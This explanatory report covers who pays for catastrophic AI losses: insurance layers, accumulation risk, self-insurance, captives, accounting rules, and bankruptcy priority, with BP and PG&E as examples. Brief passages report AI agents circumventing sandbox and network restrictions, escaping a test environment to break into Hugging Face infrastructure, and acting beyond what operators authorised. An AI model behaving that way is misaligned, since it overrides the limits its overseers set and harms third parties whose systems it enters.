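# Insurance and capital backing for catastrophic losses from AI systems

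## What is a catastrophic AI loss, and whose money pays for it first?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes damage, the company responsible or its insurer usually pays. An insurer collects a fee (the premium) from many customers and pays the losses of the few who suffer one. This works well enough for a wrongly promised refund or a deleted database, but badly for an accident that costs more than the company owns and more than its insurers have agreed to pay. The problem is most serious for frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. It also affects deployers, the far more numerous businesses that use someone else's model or agent in their own operations or products.

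Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole industry, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The warning appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* of 26 October 2026, the document a company files before offering shares to the American public. Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but better evidence about the insurance market, where Anthropic is a customer.

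### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

Insurers use "catastrophic" for rare events that cost roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Its lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. Writers on AI policy usually mean something much worse, such as mass death or the collapse of critical infrastructure.

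Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims. The settlement is large enough to be catastrophic in the insurers' sense, though nobody died and no power grid failed. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the money comes from Anthropic's own balance sheet. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, says more cautiously that insurance did not fully pay.

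Trout and colleagues set a further threshold at $50 billion, below which they expect private insurers to offer limited cover and above which virtually none. They place the 2024 CrowdStrike outage below it, with American losses in the tens of billions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars and the COVID-19 pandemic about $20 trillion, so both are above it. The threshold is rough, since they also write that private capacity starts to run out beyond the low tens of billions. No institution can insure against human extinction, so the question of who pays does not apply in that case.

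A loss is catastrophic when its cost strains or exceeds the assets and insurance of the company responsible. This relative definition is more useful than a fixed number for working out who pays. A loss of a few million dollars may be catastrophic for a start-up. For a large developer, the relevant range is hundreds of millions to tens of billions of dollars, and the example below uses $30 billion.

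### Whose loss, and how many at once

*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted production databases at PocketOS, a software company, in April 2026. Insurers call damage to the policyholder's own systems, data or operations a first-party loss. Liability is what a company owes to other people. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot invented. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google, alleging that false statements in Google's AI search feature caused it to lose contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues cite both cases. One incident can cause both kinds of loss. If a hospital's AI agent wipes patient records, the hospital has to restore them and may also face claims from the patients.

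Allianz Commercial, which insures businesses, sorts AI losses by the part that AI played. According to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), its scheme has four categories:

- direct losses, where a wrong output or action is the main cause of harm;
- related losses, where AI is a material factor in a wider dispute, for instance when shareholders sue over exaggerated claims about a company's AI;
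- accelerated losses, where AI helps a criminal to commit fraud or a cyberattack;
- dependency losses, where something else breaks and reliance on AI makes the interruption longer or dearer.

The amount an insurer must hold in reserve depends heavily on the risk that many losses will occur together, which insurers call accumulation risk. Suppose that 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance per year of a $1 million AI loss. If the losses are independent, an insurer that covers all of the businesses can expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and the total will rarely fall outside $70 million to $130 million. If instead all 10,000 use the same model, and a single defect with a 1 per cent chance per year would cause the loss at every one of them, the long-run average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in a typical year and $10 billion in a year when the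 defect occurs.

According to Trout and colleagues, three model providers account for over 80 per cent of business deployments, so a shared defect could realistically lead thousands of unrelated policyholders to claim at once. The total loss could be catastrophic even if each claim were small. CSIS compares this pattern of claims to terrorism or a pandemic.

Misuse could also cause a very large loss. According to CBS News, Anthropic told investors that bad actors could use its models to develop weapons or conduct cyberattacks. Most victims of such an attack would have no contract with the developer, and a court would have to decide how far the developer is liable for the criminal's act.

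The loss could also start without anyone intending harm. AI agents take a general instruction, form a plan and carry it out with little or no human oversight, placing orders, moving funds and modifying software. An agent may pursue its task in a way that its operator neither authorised nor expected. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that Anthropic disclosed it had observed models "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions" (a sandbox is a sealed-off testing environment). Many of the possible results are severe but still insurable, including the article's examples of unauthorised transactions by an agent and a robot that injures workers. Some experts also fear that people could lose control of a much more advanced system, causing damage on a scale for which insurers offer almost no cover.

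### What has happened so far

No catastrophic AI loss has occurred. Anthropic describes catastrophe as a possible outcome and reports no such event, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

The events so far have been smaller, though some are new in kind. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents got out of their test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced that it had contained the breach. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British disputes law firm, gives no figure for the cost. Anthropic's prospectus also cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of the unintended results of autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In an earlier case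 of deliberate misuse, Anthropic detected in September 2025 what it called a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool against roughly 30 targets worldwide. A limited number of the intrusions succeeded, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. These events show that AI systems can enter other people's computers without permission, but they are poor evidence of what a serious intrusion would cost.

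Trout and colleagues count some 800 AI-related suits filed by American consumers in 2025, up 140 per cent on 2024. Families have sued over deaths that they attribute to chatbots, and Trout and colleagues think such cases could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. Shareholders had filed 22 AI-related class actions in the United States by August 2026, against 16 in all of 2025, according to IT-Online.

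Insurers' own payments remain modest. Allianz Commercial is tracking claims worth millions of euros, including accidents that claimants blame on defective AI safety systems in vehicles. It estimates that cases like these could cost the whole industry about $100 million, and AI would not yet make its list of the top 20 causes of loss. Allianz calls this the tip of the iceberg because insurers may record an AI-assisted fraud as a crime or cyber loss, leaving it out of any count of AI losses. That reason is fair, although Allianz has a commercial interest in selling cover.

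The MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025, but use of AI grew much faster. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over the period, while the worst single incidents became more serious. They warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions. Specialist AI insurers put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in the Hindustan Times. These insurers sell cover against such liabilities, and their figure is a judgment about exposure, since no paid claim comes close to it.

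### How insurance and liability work

Under an insurance policy, the insured company pays the first part of a loss itself. This part is called the retention (the excess or deductible in car insurance). The insurer pays the next part, up to a maximum called the limit, and the company pays anything above that.

Few insurers want a very large exposure to one customer, so big companies stack policies from several insurers into a coverage tower, in which each layer pays only after the layer below has run out. A $300 million tower might consist of six $50 million layers, each from a different insurer. Insurers pass on part of their own risk by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Reinsurance helps an insurer pay claims, but it doesn't raise the limit that the customer bought. The market's capacity is the capital that insurers and reinsurers will together commit to one kind of risk,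 and it limits how large a tower can be.

How much an insurer pays also depends heavily on what counts as one event. Stewarts observe that thousands of agent actions might be a single event or many separate attacks, and that the answer can make cover very valuable or worthless. Suppose an agent breaks into 1,000 businesses and costs each $500,000, and its operator has liability cover with a $1 million retention and a $50 million limit, both per event. If the policy treats the break-ins as one event, the loss is $500 million and the insurer pays $50 million. If it treats each break-in as a separate event, every loss falls below the retention and the insurer pays nothing.

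A liability insurer pays only when the company it insures is legally responsible. Under negligence, the claimant must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Stewarts therefore considers proof that an agent "went rogue" unlikely to be enough; the claimant would also have to identify a reasonable step that the operator failed to take before or after the break-in. Under strict liability, the company owes damages for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts and legislatures have traditionally reserved that rule for unusually dangerous activities and some defective products. The choice of rule for AI could matter more to victims than the size of any policy.

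After an accident, the victim usually pays first. A business that suffers an intrusion pays for the repairs and claims on its own cyber policy long before a court decides who was at fault, and its insurer may later sue the responsible company to recover what it paid. There is some dispute over whether such a policy covers an attack by an autonomous system. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that companies are still working out whether such a system fits the usual definition of an attacker. Stewarts are more confident, saying that typical wordings cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever the intruder is. However, insurers now widely exclude state-sponsored attacks, so the victims of a campaign like that of September 2025 might have to bear the cost themselves.

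### A hypothetical $30 billion judgment

Suppose one developer's AI system causes $30 billion of damage to outsiders, and a court orders the developer to pay all of it. The $30 billion figure is invented. Suppose also that the developer has $300 million of insurance, which is roughly where OpenAI's cover reportedly stops, according to CSIS.

| Source of money | Pays | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|
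| Developer's retention | $0.1 billion | $29.9 billion |
| Insurers, up to the limit of the tower | $0.3 billion | $29.6 billion |
| Developer's other assets, as far as it can turn them into cash | $20 billion | $9.6 billion |

The insurers pay 1 per cent of the judgment. The developer pays about two-thirds, which exhausts its assets, and it would pay the victims less if lenders or suppliers also had claims on those assets in an insolvency. The remaining $9.6 billion, almost a third, falls on the victims and their own insurers unless a government pays.

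The proportions change with the size of the loss. On a judgment of $400 million, the same tower would pay three-quarters, and the developer could easily pay the rest. The developer alone pays for losses between $400 million and $20.4 billion, and others who did not cause the harm pay for anything above that. If the court applies negligence and finds that the developer took reasonable care, neither the developer nor its liability insurers owe damages, and the victims bear the full $30 billion.

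A richer developer could pay more. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports from the prospectus that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026. On paper, Anthropic could pay such a judgment in full, but it is less certain how much of that money would still be available when the judgment came.

Thirty billion dollars is also well below the $50 billion threshold that Trout and colleagues set for the private market. The example produces a shortfall because the whole loss falls on one company's small insurance tower. If the same damage had been spread across thousands of separately insured businesses, insurers might have paid much more of it. Contracts can also shift losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without a limit. Other AI vendors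 cap their liability, which according to CSIS passes the remaining risk to deployers and then to consumers.

The layers in the table differ in who bears the loss and who can set conditions on the developer. No outsider sets conditions on the developer's retention. Insurers can require tests before they sell a policy, and the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times describes their simulation testing as a de facto audit of the technology. But an insurer with $0.3 billion at stake has limited leverage over a company already risking $20 billion of its own. Anyone who agreed in advance to cover the last $9.6 billion, whether investors, a pool of rival developers or a government, would have far more to lose and a stronger reason to demand a say in how the developer runs its systems.

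## Can AI developers pay for a catastrophe themselves?

In the $30 billion example above, the developer paid about two-thirds of the judgment from its own assets, and its insurers paid 1 per cent. Covering losses with one's own money is called self-insurance. Large companies often prefer it because they avoid paying for an insurer's costs and profit, and because they may find no insurer willing to cover the largest losses. But self-insurance works only if the company still has the money after the disaster and can get at it in time.

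Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could each pay $20 billion, and probably $100 billion. After its share sale in November 2026, Anthropic could also pay either sum on paper, although paying $100 billion would leave it dependent on keeping its customers. OpenAI has published too little for outsiders to tell. The smaller developers could not pay $20 billion.

### Cash flow, earmarked money and a rich parent

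Cash flow is what a business takes in from customers, less what it pays out. It arrives gradually, so it suits bills that can be paid over several years. Anthropic's cash flow was $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to thezvi. At that rate, Anthropic would need more than two and a half years to collect $20 billion.

A disaster could also cut off a developer's income. Customers could switch to another model within days, or a court could order the developer to withdraw the one that caused the harm. Anthropic earned 47 per cent of its 2025 revenue through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, according to *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that cites Reuters. If both companies stopped offering the model, Anthropic could lose a large part of its income at once.

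A developer can pay much faster from cash it already holds, within days. In October 2025 the Reuters journalist Dey relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were exploring using investors' money to settle potential multibillion-dollar lawsuits, and that OpenAI had considered setting aside some of its funding for this. Neither company commented, and Reuters could not verify the report.

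Money that a developer earmarks internally for future victims gives them little protection. The board can reverse the decision and spend the money on computing power, and other creditors can claim a share if the company becomes insolvent. A trust for future victims is safer because the money no longer belongs to the company. However, the developer then cannot use it for anything else, which is a drawback for a business that is short of chips.

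Some developers are owned by richer companies. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and SpaceX owns xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). A parent can pay as soon as it can move the cash, and its other businesses, such as SpaceX's rocket launches, may keep earning money after an AI accident. However, a parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts. Victims can reach its money if it has given a guarantee, if it did something wrong itself, or if a court finds that the two companies were never really separate. The parent may also choose to pay to protect its reputation.

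Shareholders are in a different position from parent companies. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). They could lose their entire stakes, but owning shares does not oblige them to pay Anthropic's victims anything more.

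### Why the accounts contain no disaster reserve

Under US accounting rules, a developer cannot record a reserve for an AI disaster that has not happened. The relevant standard, ASC 450-20, comes from the Financial Accounting Standards Board. A company must record a loss when two conditions hold:

- it is probable that the company had already incurred a liability, or that an asset had lost value, by the date of the accounts;
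- the company can reasonably estimate the amount.

If a company can estimate only a range for a probable loss from a past event, and no figure in the range is a better estimate than the others, it records the lowest. If the loss is reasonably possible but not probable, the company describes it in the notes to its accounts. It cannot record a loss from a future catastrophe, however likely, because the event has not happened yet. The accounting standard also rules out general reserves for unspecified business risks, which managers could otherwise build up in good years and release in bad ones to make profits look smoother.

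A reserve in this sense is an accounting entry and does not set any money aside, so a developer can still keep $20 billion in the bank under the standard. But it cannot record those savings as an expense, and US tax law generally does not let it deduct damages until it pays them, whereas it can normally deduct a premium that it pays to an outside insurer.

A company can designate part of its retained earnings (the past profits it has kept) for disasters, but doing so doesn't set aside any cash. It would also be of little use to Anthropic, which has an accumulated deficit of $132.9 billion, according to thezvi, mostly from non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes.

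### What a captive does

A captive is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. The firm sets up the captive as a subsidiary, obtains an insurance licence for it and gives it starting capital. The firm then pays premiums to the captive, which issues a policy with a retention and a limit, as any other insurer would. After a covered loss, the captive pays the claim out of its premiums and capital.

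A captive is more formal than an earmark. An insurance regulator sets its minimum capital and can restrict withdrawals, so the parent's managers cannot spend the money as freely. The captive can also buy reinsurance. Payment may take weeks or months, depending on how long the captive needs to establish that its policy covers the loss. OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive, according to Dey.

Without reinsurance, a captive that insures only its parent doesn't move any risk away from the parent. Suppose a developer with $50 billion puts $5 billion of it into such a captive. If an accident then costs $5 billion and the captive pays all of it, the developer and captive together have $45 billion left, the same as if the developer had never set up the captive. In *Clougherty Packing v. Commissioner* (1987), a US appeals court refused a tax deduction, reasoning that a claim paid by the captive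 reduced the parent's net worth just as an uninsured claim would have.

A developer's captive insurer can reduce the group's loss by buying reinsurance. If the captive keeps the first $1 billion of a $5 billion loss and reinsurers cover the other $4 billion, the group pays $1 billion plus the price of the reinsurance. This protection depends on outsiders agreeing to take the risk, and they may have the same doubts about AI as ordinary insurers.

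A captive without reinsurance can still help victims because it is a separate legal entity. Its money may survive the parent's insolvency if it holds safe assets such as government bonds. But if it has lent the money back to its parent, it has only a claim on an insolvent company. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours an insurance mandate that bars pure captives, which insure only their owner.

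### Why a high valuation is not a reserve

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. It measures what investors think the business is worth, and the company cannot spend it. Anthropic's valuation has moved by about half a trillion dollars without any disaster. Reuters, as cited by 24 Chasa, reported in October 2026 that some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from about $2 trillion a week earlier. On its first day of trading in November, its market value was back to around $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments hardly changed between the end of June, when they were $131.7 billion, and the end of September, when they were $131.8 billion.

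A disaster would leave an AI developer owing damages and lower its share price at the same time, because investors would expect both the damages and less revenue. Other AI companies' shares could fall too. Trout compares the possible effect on the industry's reputation to that of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979. A wider fall could make it harder for investors to rescue a developer. Anthropic's recent backers, for example, include Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, whose own share prices depend partly on demand for AI.

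The developer could still try to sell new shares. Suppose investors valued it at $300 billion before the event, and the loss of customers alone halves this to $150 billion. The developer needs $100 billion for damages. The new investors' money goes straight to the victims, so all the shares together are still worth $150 billion after the sale, and the new investors will want $100 billion worth of them. They end up owning two-thirds of the company:

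new investors' share = damages ÷ value of the business after the event, before subtracting damages

A developer cannot cover damages by selling shares if the damages exceed the value of the business, because even the whole company would be worth less than the money investors put in. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would have to lose more than 93 per cent of its value before a $100 billion sale became impossible for this reason. A high valuation makes a rescue more likely, but the calculation assumes that investors know the size of the damages, and in the first weeks after an accident they probably would not.

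Raising new equity is also fairly slow. Anthropic filed its confidential registration on 1 June 2026, according to Axios, and priced its shares on 18 November, more than five months later, in a favourable market. Private investors could move faster, perhaps within weeks, and a company can sell further shares more quickly once it is listed.

The founders' control of Anthropic could make negotiations with new investors harder. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and thezvi notes that this percentage stays the same when Anthropic issues more shares. New investors could provide most of the money and still be outvoted on every ordinary matter, so they might demand a lower share price or a change in the founders' rights before investing.

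### What Anthropic has disclosed, and what it has paid

Anthropic's prospectus warns of a shortage of insurance expertise as well as capacity, so insurers may be unable to judge a catastrophic AI risk well enough to price it. More capital would solve only the capacity shortage.

National Law Review quotes another passage, in which Anthropic says it may fail to obtain some cover "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", resulting in "potentially significant uninsured losses". In effect, Anthropic is telling investors that it may be forced to self-insure. The quoted passages don't give its current policy limits or the size of the loss it has in mind, so investors cannot calculate from them how much would be uninsured.

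According to National Law Review, the risks that may exceed Anthropic's insurance include misuse by outsiders, the models' own behaviour and use in high-risk settings. Losses from wars, terrorism and natural disasters may also exceed its business interruption insurance. Anthropic's warning about these limits also makes it harder for a shareholder to argue later that the company hid the risk.

Anthropic's October filing left the number and price of the shares blank. An amended version of 2 November added third-quarter results. The company then sold the shares at $83 each, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI does not plan to go public until next year (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*), and it has no public prospectus to compare. A company can first submit a draft confidentially (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*), but it must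 normally publish the draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is the best evidence so far of how the company pays a large claim. Authors had sued over its use of pirated books, and a federal judge in California preliminarily approved the settlement in September 2025. According to Dey, a person with knowledge of the matter said Anthropic was partly using its own funds to cover potential settlements. The settlement equalled more than a tenth of the $13 billion funding round that Anthropic raised in September 2025.

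The agreement also let Anthropic spread the $1.5 billion over four payments. Two of $300 million were tied to the court's preliminary and final approval, and two of $450 million plus interest were due within 12 and 24 months of preliminary approval. By September 2026 the full $1.5 billion was about 1 per cent of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments. However, the case is weak evidence of whether a developer could pay for a catastrophe, because Anthropic negotiated the amount in advance and its revenue kept growing while it paid.

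### The $20 billion test

Trout asks whether each leading developer could survive a sudden liability of about $20 billion. He chose the figure because he believes no company has more property and liability insurance than that. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and some companies hold several. The test is therefore whether a developer could itself pay the largest bill that insurers might feasibly have covered. A company that lacks the assets to pay the damages it owes is called judgment-proof.

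Using company figures from mid-2025, Trout found it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion liability would leave Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon unable to pay, since each had net assets and revenues in the hundreds of billions. He thought insolvency was very plausible for the start-ups. Most of their value lay in software, reputation and staff, which are hard to sell in a crisis. Employees can also leave for a rival, because California does not enforce non-compete clauses.

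He was less sure about three start-ups. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, seemed the most likely of the smaller firms to raise more money if its investors did not panic. OpenAI, worth $300 billion, might do the same, but he warned that it could be forced into bankruptcy if investors rushed to sell. He considered xAI safer because of Elon Musk's fortune and a supercomputer whose chips alone were worth about $4 billion. However, Musk would not normally have to pay the company's debts, so his wealth is uncertain protection.

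The table repeats the test with newer figures where they exist. The figures for the four large technology companies come from their 2025 annual accounts; Microsoft's financial year ended in June. Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in during the year, before spending on data centres and other long-term investments.

| Developer | Money available | Could it pay $20 billion? | Could it pay $100 billion? |
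|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127 billion in cash and securities; $165 billion operating cash flow | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | $123 billion; $140 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | $95 billion; $136 billion | Yes | Yes, with some borrowing or a few months' cash flow |
| Meta | $82 billion; $116 billion | Yes | Probably, with borrowing or cuts in investment |
| Anthropic | $132 billion in September 2026; about $237 billion after adding the November share sales | Yes | On paper, if it can keep enough customers afterwards |
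| xAI | Its parent SpaceX raised about $86 billion in June 2026 | Probably, if SpaceX pays | Only with further money from SpaceX or investors |
| OpenAI | No public prospectus | Uncertain | Uncertain, and harder |
| Smaller developers | Valuations of about $1 billion to $13 billion in Trout's mid-2025 examples | No | No |

The four large companies could easily pay for a $20 billion catastrophe. At $100 billion they would have to give something up, because they already plan to spend much of their cash on AI. Amazon had about $11 billion of its 2025 operating cash flow left after capital spending, and Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios. Either company could build fewer data centres to pay victims, but contracts with builders and chip suppliers might prevent it from cutting back quickly.

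Anthropic's financial position has changed the most. It received about $79.4 billion from its public offering, according to Hindustan Times, and another $26 billion from a private sale to a group of technology companies, according to The Tech Portal. With its September balance, that makes about $237 billion, before fees and any spending since. A $20 billion payment would use less than a tenth of that.

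A $100 billion payment would leave Anthropic with about $137 billion, but the company has committed to spending about $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. The Tech Portal also reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. At that pace, a year's revenue would be about $68 billion, which would roughly cover the next year's commitments and leave almost nothing for salaries and other costs.

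If revenue stopped, paying the commitments alone would reduce the $137 billion to about $67 billion within a year, and more than $800 billion of commitments would remain. Anthropic could not avoid most of them by using less computing power, because about 80 per cent of the computing commitments in its October prospectus were contracts that it could not cancel or had to pay for regardless of use, according to 24 Chasa. Ortutay reports that it also has $6.2 billion of debt. Without the November share sales, a $100 billion payment would have left Anthropic with about $32 billion, less than half of what it must pay suppliers over the following year.

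Whether xAI could pay depends mainly on its parent, SpaceX. The $86 billion SpaceX raised would cover the smaller liability several times over if most of it is still unspent, but SpaceX raised that money for its own plans. OpenAI may well have enough to cover $20 billion, but it has not filed accounts, so outsiders can't check how much cash it holds or how much it has already promised to suppliers.

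Trout concludes that developers' lack of assets is not the main reason to want them insured, which he says surprised him because he had earlier argued the opposite. The newer figures support this conclusion for the large companies and, for a $20 billion loss, for Anthropic. The support is weaker for a $100 billion loss. Trout also expected the start-ups to end up either very judgment-proof (unable to pay what a court awards) or not judgment-proof at all. Anthropic's rise shows that a developer's ability to pay can change in little more than a year. Anthropic could lose that ability as quickly if its revenue fell while its computing contracts continued.

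### How BP paid for Deepwater Horizon

A company can pay for a catastrophe almost entirely by itself, as BP did after the Deepwater Horizon accident. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP had decided in the early 1990s to stop buying outside insurance for most of its largest risks because it thought it could bear them better than the insurance market could. Its captive insurer, Jupiter Insurance, reportedly had a limit of $700 million per event. By early 2018 the accident had cost BP about $65 billion before tax, roughly 90 times that limit.

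BP held about $8 billion in cash at the end of 2009, far less than the $65 billion that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost it, but its operations had brought in almost $28 billion that year. In June 2010, under pressure from the White House, it agreed to put $20 billion into a trust for claims. It pledged American assets as security until it had paid the full amount, which it did in 2012. It also cancelled three quarterly dividends, saving about $8 billion, and agreed to sell oilfields, refineries and other assets for about $38 billion. Its partners and contractors contributed more than $5 billion.

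BP recorded the cost in its accounts much sooner than it paid it. In 2010 it took a charge of $40.9 billion, which included money it expected to pay in later years. In 2012 it agreed to pay about $4.5 billion to settle criminal charges and claims by the American securities regulator. In 2016 a court approved BP's $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and five Gulf states, payable in instalments into the 2030s.

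BP's shares lost about half of their value between the explosion and the end of June 2010. At the lowest point, its market value had fallen by around $100 billion, more than the accident finally cost, so a large share sale then would have been very expensive for existing owners. BP avoided one because banks would still lend to it, buyers wanted its oilfields, and its other wells kept producing.

Anthropic has far more cash than BP had, but much less that it could sell or rely on after a catastrophe. It rents much of its computing power, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal. A rival might buy its models and hire its staff, although a model that had just caused a disaster could be worth very little. A defect in a developer's main model could also affect most of its products at once, whereas BP's well was one of many. BP could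 promise payments into the 2030s because the US government and the Gulf states expected it to still be producing oil then. A developer whose customers had left would struggle to make the same promise.

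## What happens when the loss exceeds what the developer can pay?

BP could pay for Deepwater Horizon over many years because it stayed in business. A developer that owed more than it could raise would probably file for bankruptcy, and its creditors would divide what was left. Its shareholders would not normally have to cover the shortfall, because they have limited liability. This protection makes it easier to raise money from people who will never run the company, but it also means that victims bear any damages the company cannot pay.

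### Who gets paid first in bankruptcy

A US company can file under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, in which a trustee sells its assets, or under Chapter 11, in which it keeps operating while it negotiates a plan with its creditors. Either filing immediately halts most lawsuits against the company. In a simple Chapter 7 case, the trustee pays in this order:

1. secured lenders, out of the particular assets that the company pledged to them;
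2. the costs of the bankruptcy itself, then certain wages and taxes;
3. general unsecured creditors, including injured people, suppliers and bondholders without collateral;
4. fines and punitive damages, which punish the company instead of compensating anyone;
5. shareholders.

For example, a lender with a $10 billion loan secured on chips worth $7 billion receives the $7 billion first, then joins the unsecured creditors for the other $3 billion. If the unsecured claims add up to four times the money left, each creditor receives 25 per cent of its unsecured claim.

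Secured lenders rank first because they bargained in advance for a claim on a specific asset, and they charge less interest in return. They normally register the claim publicly, so other lenders can see it and charge more for ranking behind it. Injured people never chose to become creditors, so they cannot adjust their terms in this way. The developer and its bank can therefore agree on a cheap loan partly at the expense of future victims. A developer could even borrow against its chips and pay the cash to shareholders, although courts can reverse payments that leave a company insolvent.

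Under American maritime law, people injured by a ship are generally paid before the bank that holds its mortgage. If people harmed by an AI system were similarly paid before the developer's lenders, lenders would have a reason to check the developer's safety before lending. They would also charge more interest, which could leave the developer with less money for precautions.

### What data-centre debt and leases do to the order

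Chips and data centres are among the few things an AI developer uses that a creditor could easily sell, but lenders also like to take them as collateral. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, has borrowed billions of dollars against its Nvidia chips since 2023. A developer that leases these assets does not own them. In October 2025 Meta arranged to lease a large data centre in Louisiana from a joint venture in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80 per cent. If such a tenant went bankrupt, its victims could not force a sale of the building.

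The tenant's unpaid contracts could hurt victims more. A company in bankruptcy can usually choose which continuing contracts to keep. If it keeps one, it must make up the missed payments and keep paying in full, ahead of the victims. If it drops one, the supplier can claim damages as an unsecured creditor, with the same rank as the victims. The Bankruptcy Code limits a landlord's claim for future rent to roughly one to three years' worth. That limit would not apply if a contract for computing power doesn't count as a lease of property, and it may not.

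Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments are far larger than its debt, so its suppliers' claims threaten future victims' compensation more than its banks' claims do. Suppose a developer has $50 billion left for unsecured creditors and owes victims $100 billion. With no other claims, the victims receive $50 billion. If suppliers also claim $300 billion for broken contracts, every creditor receives 12.5 per cent of its claim, and the victims get $12.5 billion. Suppliers would normally have to subtract from their claims whatever they could earn by renting the same capacity to someone else. Their claims could therefore be small if chips were still scarce, and very large if the accident had frightened customers away from AI altogether.

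### How PG&E paid its wildfire victims

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, went through this process after its equipment started wildfires that killed more than 100 people, according to KQED's *PG&E Exits Bankruptcy, Pays $5 Billion Into Wildfire Fund*. Californian courts had held utilities liable for property damage from their equipment even when the utilities had taken reasonable care. PG&E said that its liabilities for the 2017 and 2018 fires could exceed $30 billion, which Utility Dive noted excluded punitive damages and fines. BNN Bloomberg (2019) put PG&E's liability insurance at about $840 million for the year from August 2017 and $1.4 billion for the following year. Together, these would have covered less than 8 per cent of $30 billion.

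PG&E's shares fell 52 per cent on the day it announced that it was preparing to file for bankruptcy, according to Reuters' *PG&E prepares bankruptcy filing after California wildfires*. It filed under Chapter 11 on 29 January 2019. The petition listed about $51 billion of liabilities against more than $71 billion of assets. KQED's *PG&E Files for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy Protection* (2019) reported that PG&E officials said the company needed protection because it could not borrow enough cash to cover its operating costs. A company can therefore go bankrupt even when its assets exceed its liabilities, if those assets are power lines it can't sell quickly.

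PG&E agreed to pay more than $25 billion for the fires. About $11 billion went to insurers that had already compensated their own customers, or to investors who had bought those insurers' claims. Another $1 billion went to local governments. The American Bankruptcy Institute points out that both groups received only cash. The fire victims' settlement was nominally worth $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares. According to NS Energy's *PG&E obtains all financing necessary to emerge from Chapter 11*, a trust for the victims received:

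- $5.4 billion in cash on 1 July 2020;
- another $1.35 billion in cash in two instalments, in 2021 and 2022;
- 22.19 per cent of PG&E's shares.

More than 85 per cent of the victims who voted accepted the plan, under which PG&E's existing shareholders kept part of the company. The victims' consent mattered because a class of unsecured creditors that rejects a Chapter 11 plan can normally insist on full payment before shareholders keep anything.

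The trust paid each victim a fixed percentage of their approved claim and raised it as more money came in:

| Date | Total paid so far, as a share of each approved claim |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | 30 per cent |
| February 2022 | 45 per cent |
| January 2023 | 60 per cent |
| April 2024 | 66 per cent |
| October 2024 | 70 per cent |
| October 2026 | 71.25 per cent |

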